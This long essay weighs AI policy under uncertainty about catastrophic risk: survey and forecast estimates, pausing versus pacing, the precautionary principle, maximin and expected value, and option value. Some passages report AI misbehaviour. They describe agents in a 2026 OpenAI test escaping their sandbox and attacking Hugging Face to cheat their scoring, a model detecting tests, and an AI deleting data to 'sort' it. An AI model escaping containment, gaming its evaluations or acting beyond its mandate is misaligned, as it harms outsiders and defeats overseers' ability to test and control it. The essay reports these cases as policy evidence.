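# Caution and Compromise in AI Policy under Uncertainty about the Danger

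## What is uncertain, and what a cautious policy could mean

Governments have to decide how fast to let artificial intelligence (AI) advance before anyone knows how dangerous it is. The decision mainly concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Frontier models write software, answer scientific questions and, as "agents", carry out long tasks with little supervision. The people who build them hope for cures and faster economic growth, but many of these people also think that a future model could help terrorists make a biological weapon, or could escape human control.

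Suppose a legislator must vote on a bill that would slow AI development. Expert testimony will not settle the matter, because one witness may put the chance that AI wipes out humanity or permanently strips it of power below 1%, another may put it above 50%, and neither can show where the other went wrong. If she votes yes and the danger was small, sick people wait longer for treatments and a rival country may catch up. But if the danger was large, voting no may be a mistake that nobody can undo. Postponing the vote also carries risk, because companies keep building AI while she waits.

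### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. Knight called a situation risky when the probabilities can be measured. A car insurer does not know which of its customers will crash this year, but it can estimate from decades of records roughly how many will, and it sets its premiums to match. Under uncertainty, people can name the possible outcomes but have no reliable probabilities for them. A nineteen-year-old choosing a profession knows that it may thrive, shrink or disappear over the next forty years, but she cannot work out the odds from past cases.

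The danger from advanced AI is much closer to the second case. Machines that outdo people at everything have never existed, so there are no past cases to count. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the largest survey of AI researchers, notes that the survey's figures are expert guesses about an unprecedented danger, not calculations from observed frequencies.

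Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can inspect it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the picture of AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, every estimate of the danger is partly a forecast of what companies and governments will do about it, a difficulty the insurer doesn't have. A reader commenting on Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, argued that some optimistic forecasters probably expect governments to restrict the technology, so a legislator who cites their low numbers as a reason not to restrict it is arguing in a circle.

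### What researchers and forecasters estimate

AI researchers have been giving numerical estimates of this uncertain danger for a decade. AI Impacts, a research group, ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio, it sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI venues. About 10% replied, and the analysis included 1,580 respondents. The main question asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. A year earlier, 1,321 researchers had answered the same question with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

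The median doesn't show how widely the estimates vary, which a legislator needs to know. According to the quartiles Hanania reports, a quarter of the 2024 respondents put the danger at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more. In the 2023 round, answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

Critics have also attacked the question itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the framing of the 2023 round steers people towards catastrophe. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that the group assigns different versions of the question at random, and that all three versions had medians of 5% or 10% in 2023. This addresses the worry about small changes of wording better than it answers the critics, since every version mentions extinction. When another study put an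 open question to more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, Portfolio reports. The two results are compatible, because a person can think a disaster 10% likely and still worry more from day to day about deepfakes. But the 10% figure should be read as a response to a question that raised the subject. AI Impacts' sample also probably contains too few people from the frontier companies, which publish less than they used to.

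Forecasting panels give lower figures for a narrower outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a round held between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. Disempowerment without mass death did not count. The institute asked this for a world of slow progress, where AI remains a capable assistant, and for a world of fast progress, where by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. For the slow world the median expert gave 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. For the fast world the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%, which makes the estimate for 2100 five times as high.

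Forecasters give higher probabilities for smaller disasters. The same panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late 2025 study of 272 experts that used the Delphi method, in which a panel rates the same items over several rounds. Assuming business as usual, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The study's definition of a catastrophe makes this result less alarming than it looks beside the other figures. Its examples are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a single bad hurricane can cause losses that large.

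Users of Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, are at the low end of the estimates. In March 2026 they put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% from all causes, with about 3 percentage points due to AI, according to a later revision of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg are at the high end. They answered 60 to 80% when the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, others in the poll thought the danger low and the evidence for it very weak, while a third group said that people know far too little to make an estimate. This third answer describes Knight's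 uncertainty, which a survey that accepts only percentages cannot record.

### What they disagree about

Much of the disagreement is about whether AI will soon improve itself. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, held in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent dangers. The fear is of recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of models builds a better one, faster than anyone can check them. Researchers at the frontier companies took explosive growth more seriously than academics did. The company researchers see unreleased systems, which is a reason to listen to them, but their workplaces also attract people who already expect such growth.

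A second split is over what kind of thing an advanced AI would be. *The Economics of p(doom)* summarises a 2025 survey as finding one camp that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The survey itself, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many experts who are highly skilled in machine learning have limited exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. Some sceptics might worry more if they read about those ideas, but people who already fear AI are also more likely to read about its safety, and a survey taken at one moment cannot easily separate the two effects.

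Optimists and pessimists on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel agreed that faster AI progress raises the danger because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about how severe the harm would become. Some expected smaller accidents to frighten governments into adopting protective rules before any catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

It is also uncertain how hard the remaining safety problem is. Amodei believes that with the right choices people can make the danger "very small". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the danger that small would take many years of slowdown.

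Agreement on the size of the danger would not produce agreement on policy. When AI Impacts asked researchers in December 2024 which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that by November 2026 more than half of the respondents to another survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may well have shifted between the two surveys, but their questions differ too much for the results to show by how much.

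### "Go slowly" as advice to a legislator

Most people would advise a legislator to go slowly if they were told that nobody knows how dangerous AI is. This advice could mean being cautious about the technology, by slowing or limiting the development or use of AI until people know more or have better protection. It could also mean being cautious about regulation, by holding off on binding rules until people better understand the danger or the effects of the rules.

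Uncertainty about the danger of AI does not by itself settle whether to regulate it. Legislators on both sides can argue that little is known and that it would be foolish to rush. If a bill required companies to get a permit before training a very large model, a legislator who is cautious about the technology would vote for it, because an unsafe model may do harm that no later law can repair. A colleague who is cautious about regulation would vote against it, because the permits may miss the dangerous models, shut out small competitors and prove hard to repeal.

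A parliament that spends four years on AI hearings may look prudent, but its policy is permissive, whatever its members intend, because it delays the rules without slowing the technology. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the political system to Treebeard, Tolkien's ancient tree-creature, who needs a whole day to greet another tree while an army cuts down his forest. Amodei writes that in four years, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

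### Pause, pacing and limits on release

Cautious AI policies can also do very different things. A pause is a temporary stop to improving frontier capabilities. As the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours (2026) explains, companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and people could still use today's ChatGPT.

Pacing limits how fast frontier capabilities improve without stopping them. One way to do this is for governments to cap the computing power a company may use to train a single model and raise the cap slowly. Engineers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same computing power, however, which weakens the cap. 80,000 Hours also describes safety checkpoints, which lie somewhere between pacing and a pause. A company builds freely until a model reaches some dangerous level of ability, such as very skilled hacking. It must then prove that it can control the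 model before making it more powerful. The delay lasts as long as the proof takes, so a checkpoint becomes a pause if the proof takes years. Checkpoints therefore depend on the tests, and testers found that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model of 2026, could detect about half the time that it was being tested.

A limit on release delays customers' access to a model without restricting development. An opinion piece in Observer recommends this as a form of pacing and compares it to drug approval, in which laboratories keep inventing compounds but pharmacies sell only those that have passed safety tests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that release delays are not pacing, because they do not slow the growth of capabilities. ChinaTalk's argument is stronger, because an unreleased model, unlike a drug awaiting approval, can help its developer build the next one. Thieves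 can also copy the model before its release. A limit on release protects the public from a bad product but does much less against a model that causes trouble inside the laboratory.

### From the 2023 letter to December 2026

The idea of a pause reached a wide audience in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter called "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. The companies did not pause. In May of that year, many of the field's best-known scientists signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but did not recommend a pace for AI development.

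In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, roughly 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scoring them and to cheat it. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. A limit on releasing models would not have prevented the attack, because the agents were running in OpenAI's own test.

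*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay from September 2026, calls on the industry to slow down because of the incident and because AI had begun to speed up its own development. Amodei concedes that the attack hurt no one and did little economic damage, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet. That is one person's forecast about systems that did not yet exist. The attack is firmer evidence, since it showed that agents will sometimes do serious things to outsiders that nobody requested, but it does not show how likely a catastrophe is. Amodei asked for independent evaluators inside each company, then for coordination among companies in democracies, and finally for coordination between governments worldwide. Pacing, he wrote, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He also thought that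 the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense because the models were then too weak to teach anyone much about their dangers. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

On 30 November Amodei published the second part. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its own security and the model's alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). The company would also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week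 pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), so even this was much less than a pause. A few hours after Amodei published the second part, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI may become.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. The post does accept that something was delayed, because the company's stock-market prospectus had already disclosed a delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

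Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland replied the next day that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement with China. Lifland would have it resume only if the talks fail, and then as slowly as it can without losing to China.

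## Whether uncertainty is a reason to regulate

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much to slow AI development, but both want governments to act on a danger that nobody can measure. Environmental lawyers have argued for decades about this kind of reasoning, which they call the precautionary principle. The principle is a family of rules that share one idea, that lack of proof is no reason to leave a possible serious harm unregulated. The mildest version requires very little, while the strictest would stop almost any new technology, so a legislator who hears the principle quoted in a debate about AI should ask which version the speaker means.

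### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle developed in West Germany in the 1970s in response to acid rain and North Sea pollution. It now has more than twenty definitions, and *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) picks out three of increasing strictness.

The weak form of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992. Under it, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

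The strong form is the Wingspread Statement, which 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists signed in Wisconsin in 1998. It calls for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, "even if some cause-and-effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. A third version, which Kaivanto calls super-strong, bans a risky activity "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". He points out that this requires more certainty than an American court needs to convict someone of a crime.

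The bill would require a company to get a permit before training a very large model. Under the Rio wording, an opponent cannot defeat it by saying that nobody has proved the danger, but he can by showing that permits cost too much for the protection they give, because the wording covers only cost-effective measures. The Wingspread wording does not mention costs, and it puts the burden of proof on the company. Under the super-strong version, no company could train a frontier model, since nobody can prove before a model exists that it will do no damage.

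The precautionary principle already has legal force in some form. The European Union wrote it into the Maastricht treaty of 1992. In *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, traces the EU's AI Act to the principle and sees the same approach in the trials that American regulators require for new drugs. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that precaution is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate the risk of extinction from AI. They concede that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact contours. Even if they are right, states would still have to choose between a pause, a permit and a reporting rule.

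### Choosing by the worst outcome

Advocates of strong precaution have to explain why an unproven danger should outweigh benefits that look almost certain. Many of them rely on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best.

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, takes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. If you choose option A, you will either receive $100 or be shot. If you choose B, you will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. You don't know how likely any of these outcomes is. Maximin selects B, and most people would agree.

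They agree because the example meets three conditions that the philosopher John Rawls set for using the rule: the chooser cannot assign probabilities, he cares very little about gaining more than the safe option guarantees, and the risky option could have an outcome he can hardly accept. Gardiner built a "core" precautionary principle on these conditions, under which people should take precautions against the worst case when all three hold. He added that the threat must be credible, so that people cannot justify precautions by inventing a catastrophe.

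Sunstein's own rule is more flexible. In his book *Laws of Fear* (2005) he called it the anti-catastrophe principle, and his 2024 article discusses a similar Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle. Regulators may take special measures against a catastrophe of unknown probability, but they must also weigh the burdens and new dangers those measures create. Sunstein thinks maximin makes most sense when one option has by far the worse worst case, the possible gains are similar, and caution sacrifices little. He offers no formula for harder cases, but he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the chance of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more is imprudent. He names AI among his examples.

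Someone who wants AI regulation can turn these ideas into an argument with five premises:

1. AI may cause a catastrophe.
2. Nobody can give a reliable probability for it.
3. In such cases the worst outcome should decide.
4. Regulation improves the worst outcome.
5. The costs of regulation are not themselves catastrophic.

If all five are true, governments should regulate. Each of them has critics.

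### Whether the threat is credible

The best-known critics are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that readers would demand evidence if the two of them announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, and that governments should hold claims about AI risk to the same standard.

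In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, a reply on the legal website Lawfare, Tokson (2024) argues that an AI catastrophe, unlike an alien landing, consists of steps that have precedents. Machines already outdo people in narrow domains such as chess and Go. AI systems have pursued goals their makers did not intend, including one that learned to sort data quickly by deleting it. And since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate. None of these cases is an AI takeover, but they give the concern some basis in fact.

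Narayanan and Kapoor make a better objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that ordinary commercial caution will remove dangerous systems early. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important.

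The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 counts against this. OpenAI was still testing the agents internally, so customers had not had a chance to distrust them. According to Fortune (2026), several outside experts believe the incident may have reached the "critical" level of danger at which OpenAI had promised to pause development. OpenAI had not confirmed this. The attack is weak evidence that AI will cause extinction, but the first premise requires only a credible threat.

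Sunstein remarks in a footnote that anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has assigned it a probability close to zero. By the same reasoning, anyone who calls a threat credible has put its probability above some minimum. An advocate of precaution therefore cannot claim complete ignorance. She must claim to know enough to take the danger seriously but not enough to assign it a specific probability.

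### The dispute over extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor defend the second premise more thoroughly than most advocates of precaution do, but draw the opposite conclusion from it. They say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past cases, but there are none for extinction by AI. The second is to deduce the probability from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, whereas the danger from AI depends on technical progress and on what governments do. The third is for forecasters to offer their own judgement and point to their record.

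Estimates of the danger from AI differ widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterwards, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or higher, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave values too close to zero to be visible on a graph of the results.

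A good forecasting record is weak evidence that someone estimates rare dangers accurately, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, because exaggerating them barely worsens a forecaster's score. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, and the second does too, except that he never reports less than a floor of ε = 0.01. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their forecasts differ only on the fraction ε of events that fall below the floor. On those events the second forecaster loses roughly ε under the logarithmic scoring rule, so his average score is worse by roughly ε². Luck also affects scores. With a variance of about 0.1 per forecast, the average over N forecasts varies by about √(0.1/N). Distinguishing the difference in skill from luck therefore takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million. Under the Brier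 score, another common measure, it takes on the order of 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

So a person who says 1% when the truth is one in a million can still have an excellent record. This calculation shows that nobody could detect the exaggeration, but not that anyone exaggerates. To argue that forecasters do exaggerate, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on selection. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons forecasters might underestimate the danger. In their view, only those who want to restrict freedom have to justify their numbers.

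Narayanan and Kapoor draw on political philosophy to place the burden of proof on those who want to regulate. They hold that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development and should instead choose policies that help even if the danger is negligible. Tokson objects that this principle, taken seriously, would invalidate much of existing law. This seems right, since reasonable people reject the beliefs behind many taxes and building codes.

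Tokson mainly argues that regulators have often acted without reliable numbers, for instance on pandemics, climate change and genetically modified organisms. He also writes that in one survey a majority of AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or its equivalent. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the latest at the time, a majority did so for some versions of the question but not all.

He is less convincing when he defends the use of numbers. He suggests estimating the chance of very capable AI, the chance that it is misaligned, and the chance that a misaligned AI destroys humanity, and then multiplying the three. If one person gives each step 10% and another gives each 90%, the first arrives at 0.1% and the second at 73%. The method usefully shows where two people disagree, but it doesn't reduce their disagreement. Its reliance on precedent is another weakness. In *Dark Speculation*,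 Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) warn of the "Lucretius problem", the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones. They think analysts have not even listed the ways in which AI could do large-scale harm, and propose that analysts systematically write and refine catastrophic scenarios before assigning probabilities.

Tokson also recommends maximin for AI, which fits badly with his method of estimating the probability. Maximin is designed for people who cannot estimate probabilities, so a legislator has little reason to use it if experts can.

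A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay asked how they could say that restrictions would probably increase the danger if nobody can estimate it. The reader also asked whether a good policy should help even if the danger turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this in their 2025 essay by calling for policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong, a standard that applies to optimistic assumptions too.

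In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes warranted but say that it needs a stronger justification than other policies. The justification must be stronger still if the policy burdens people who did not cause the harm, or if the government imposes it by decree instead of through the legislature. They consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild step and licences for new models a drastic one. They are less opposed to precaution than they were in 2024, when they rejected it outright, but they still prefer resilience, meaning a society better able to absorb harm.

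Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* have mainly attacked its account of AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of its claims, including that society will adopt advanced AI slowly. A legal scholar reviewing the essay in Jotwell notes that its argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. Legislators can regulate those without taking any view on extinction.

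### What maximin and expected value recommend

If nobody has a reliable probability, then by the third premise the legislator should look at the worst outcome. The following table shows the result, with invented numbers for the value of each outcome to society.

| | AI turns out safe | AI turns out disastrous |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the technology | +100 | −10,000 |
| Ban the technology | 0 | 0 |

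Under maximin, she compares −10,000 with 0 and bans the technology. She would do the same whether the chance of disaster were one in ten or one in a trillion, because the rule doesn't depend on probability.

The usual alternative is expected value: multiply each outcome by its probability and add the results. If p is the probability of disaster, allowing the technology is worth

100 × (1 − p) − 10,000 × p = 100 − 10,100p,

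and banning it is worth 0. Allowing it is better if p is below about 0.99%, and banning it is better if p is above that. With the median superforecaster's 0.38% from the 2022 tournament, allowing the technology is worth about +62. With the median AI expert's 3%, it is worth −203. The legislator's vote depends on which group she believes, and if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, neither group's number has a sound basis.

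The −10,000 is also a guess. If she thinks extinction is a hundred times worse because it also prevents all future lives, the dividing line drops from about 1% to about 0.01%. As the loss grows without limit, the line approaches zero, and expected value gives the same answer as maximin. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal hell is reason enough to believe in God.

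Economists have long objected that only a person with infinite aversion to risk would follow maximin. Sunstein thinks this objection fails under pure uncertainty, because it assumes the chooser knows that disaster is improbable, and she doesn't. The objection does succeed when she knows that the probability lies within a low range, such as 0.02% to 0.05%.

A regulator can also decide without an exact number by knowing the range it falls in, an approach Sunstein calls break-even analysis. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, a regulator should adopt it, even without knowing where in that range the benefits fall. In the table above, a ban would be the better choice if everyone agreed that p was between 2% and 20%. But experts' estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, so this method can't settle the choice.

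A more serious difficulty is that AI does not meet Rawls's second condition, because people care a great deal about what they might gain from it. Sunstein writes that eliminating the worst cases of AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He adds that the once-standard examples of where to apply maximin, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, now look badly out of date. Countries that avoided both technologies gave up real benefits to prevent catastrophes that many people now consider unlikely.

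Maximin could also bankrupt a society that faces several such dangers. Sunstein imagines a society with twenty possible catastrophes of unknown probability and many lesser harms, some of them 90% likely. If it spends whatever it takes on the first catastrophe, it may have nothing left for the harms that are very likely to happen.

So the third premise is too strong. A more defensible version would give the worst outcome great weight when avoiding it has only minor drawbacks. The argument then depends heavily on what regulation achieves and what its drawbacks are, which are the subjects of the last two premises.

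### Whether regulation helps and what it could destroy

Tokson writes that maximin justifies regulation that reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe. Taken literally, maximin supports only measures that make catastrophe impossible, because only they improve the worst outcome. A permit law might make catastrophe less likely, but the worst outcome would still be extinction. The sensible repair is to prefer a smaller chance of catastrophe to a larger one, even if nobody knows the size of either. But the legislator then has to ask how much the law would reduce that chance. In the table, a law that cut p from 3% to 2% would be worth about 101 units, before subtracting its costs. Another reader of the 2024 essay observed that estimates of the chance of doom do not show how much a particular law would change it.

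Regulation may also make things worse. Narayanan and Kapoor worry especially about what they call nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI through measures such as licences and bans on openly downloadable models. If only a few companies are allowed to build such models, many products will depend on the same few systems and share their weaknesses. Only those companies' staff will have the deep access that safety research needs. And if someone steals a model, a society that relied on restricting access will have prepared few other defences.

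These worries about licences are reasonable, but they do not apply to every kind of regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support transparency requirements, whistleblower protection and mandatory accident reports. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) name two steps that governments could take soon: well-structured disclosure programmes and legal protection for outside researchers who test models. It is hard to see how either could make a catastrophe more likely. Advocates should therefore defend the fourth premise separately for each measure.

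Sunstein's most famous objection concerns the fifth premise. He has argued since *Laws of Fear* that a strict precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, because precautions create dangers of their own. A ban on genetically modified crops removes one uncertain risk, but it may also deprive very poor people of cheap food. Similarly, if a government bans advanced AI models, a pandemic might kill millions whom a banned model could have helped to save, or a hostile state might be the only one with the technology. The "ban" row of the table then also contains a catastrophe. If that catastrophe is as bad as the other, maximin produces a tie, and the legislator cannot use it to choose.

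A defender of precaution can reply with Gardiner's requirement that threats be credible. This rules out the most far-fetched dangers of regulating, but a pandemic is a credible threat. A stronger reply is that extinction is permanent, while people can usually still get a benefit that has been delayed. This supports a temporary limit better than a permanent ban. However, people who die before a delayed treatment arrives never benefit from it, and Tokson concedes that regulation might be unjustified if the uncertain benefits of AI probably outweigh its uncertain harms.

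The two premises are also hard to satisfy together. A duty to report accidents easily satisfies the fifth premise because it has no catastrophic costs, but it would do little to stop a model that was already out of control. A worldwide ban might do a great deal to prevent that situation, but its costs could be enormous. The precautionary argument is therefore most secure for the measures that protect least. To extend it to a long pause, an advocate needs some estimate of what the pause would prevent and what it would cost, and the argument was supposed to work without such estimates.

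### Permission by default

Opponents of precaution often argue that the law should allow an innovation until someone proves it harmful. Adam Thierer, a libertarian policy analyst, defends this approach, which he calls permissionless innovation, in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022). Winter and Bullock write in *Radical Optionality* (2026) that, for AI, it would mean that the government enforces existing laws and helps companies agree on voluntary standards.

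Thierer's main reason is that people learn by trying things. If regulators forbid experiments until someone has proved them safe, nobody makes the mistakes that lead to safer designs. He quotes Wilbur Wright, who said that anyone who wants perfect safety should sit on a fence and watch the birds. Thierer also argues that precautionary rules can be too narrow as well as too broad, because regulators write them to prevent the harms they can imagine, and many problems appear only in use.

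AEI's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* comes to a similar conclusion with less emphasis on freedom. It recommends rules for specific uses of AI over general risk management, and recommends that governments work out how victims of harm can obtain redress. Under this approach, a hospital's diagnostic tool and a bank's lending tool would have different rules, and lawmakers would not need to foresee everything a general-purpose model might do.

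Both proposals suit harms that a society can survive and correct. Courts can compensate the victims of a bad lending tool, and the bank can fix it, but extinction would leave nobody to compensate, and an AI takeover would leave nobody in a position to learn from it. Thierer accepts the most severe precautions where harms are, for example, highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic, and he applies this to autonomous weapons. But he also says that critics must prove an AI risk with proper risk analysis, which nobody can do for the danger discussed here. The Wingspread signatories instead put the burden of proof on the developer, who cannot prove that a future model is safe. Since neither side can prove its case, the choice of who bears the burden decides the outcome.

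### Counting both errors

Kaivanto's proposal places the burden on neither side. A regulator can err by blocking a safe technology (a type I error) or by admitting a dangerous one (a type II error). Kaivanto observes that the weak precautionary principle is compatible with a weak "innovation principle", which requires governments to assess how their rules affect innovation, once the regulator counts both errors in full.

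He borrows a model from signal detection theory, the mathematics of deciding whether a faint reading is a real signal or noise. The regulator divides the expected cost of wrongly blocking the technology by the expected cost of wrongly admitting it. She should stop the technology (a red light) if the ratio is small enough, allow it (green) if the ratio is large enough, and let it proceed under observation (amber) if the ratio is in between. The better the science is at telling dangerous systems from safe ones, the more extreme the ratio has to be before she makes a final decision.

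If the science cannot tell safe technologies from dangerous ones, the amber range disappears. The regulator should stop the technology if the ratio is below 1 and allow it if the ratio is above 1. In the table, wrongly blocking a safe technology costs 100 and wrongly admitting a dangerous one costs 10,000. At the superforecasters' 0.38% the ratio is about 2.6, which means green. At the AI experts' 3% it is about 0.3, which means red. The dividing line is again 0.99%, so a regulator who counts both errors still needs the missing probability of danger. Kaivanto expects that when the public loses trust in the science, each interest group will follow its own view of the costs and society will polarise.

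For many products, regulators can learn how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be by running a "sandbox", a trial limited in time and scale so that mistakes do little damage. For example, a city could let twenty self-driving taxis operate in one district for six months. In the revised version of his paper, however, Kaivanto concludes that sandboxes are unsuitable for foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. People can use such a model for almost anything, so nobody can credibly say in advance how serious the consequences of a wrong decision about it would be.

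## When waiting to learn is worth the delay

A regulator who cannot judge a technology today can postpone her decision until she knows more. People go without the technology in the meantime, so waiting is worthwhile only if she learns enough to make up for what they lose. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s. They first studied it in decisions about wild land and forests, and in the past few years several have applied the same reasoning to AI.

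### Option value

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) asked when a society should develop wild land, given that it can still build later if it waits but cannot restore the wilderness once it builds. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) studied the same problem for a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners at the time usually replaced uncertain future benefits with their average and then chose the better project. Henry showed that this method leads to too many irreversible decisions, even for a planner who does not mind risk.

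The method goes wrong because it ignores that the planner can act on what she learns later. If she finds out that people value the forest highly, she can keep it, provided she hasn't already cut it down. Option value is the gain from keeping the choice open until she knows more.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. Let W be the later benefit of leaving the land wild and D the later benefit of developing it. Both are uncertain now, but the planner will know them when the second period starts. If E stands for an average over everything that might turn out to be true, then

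option value = E[max(W, D)] − max(E[W], E[D]).

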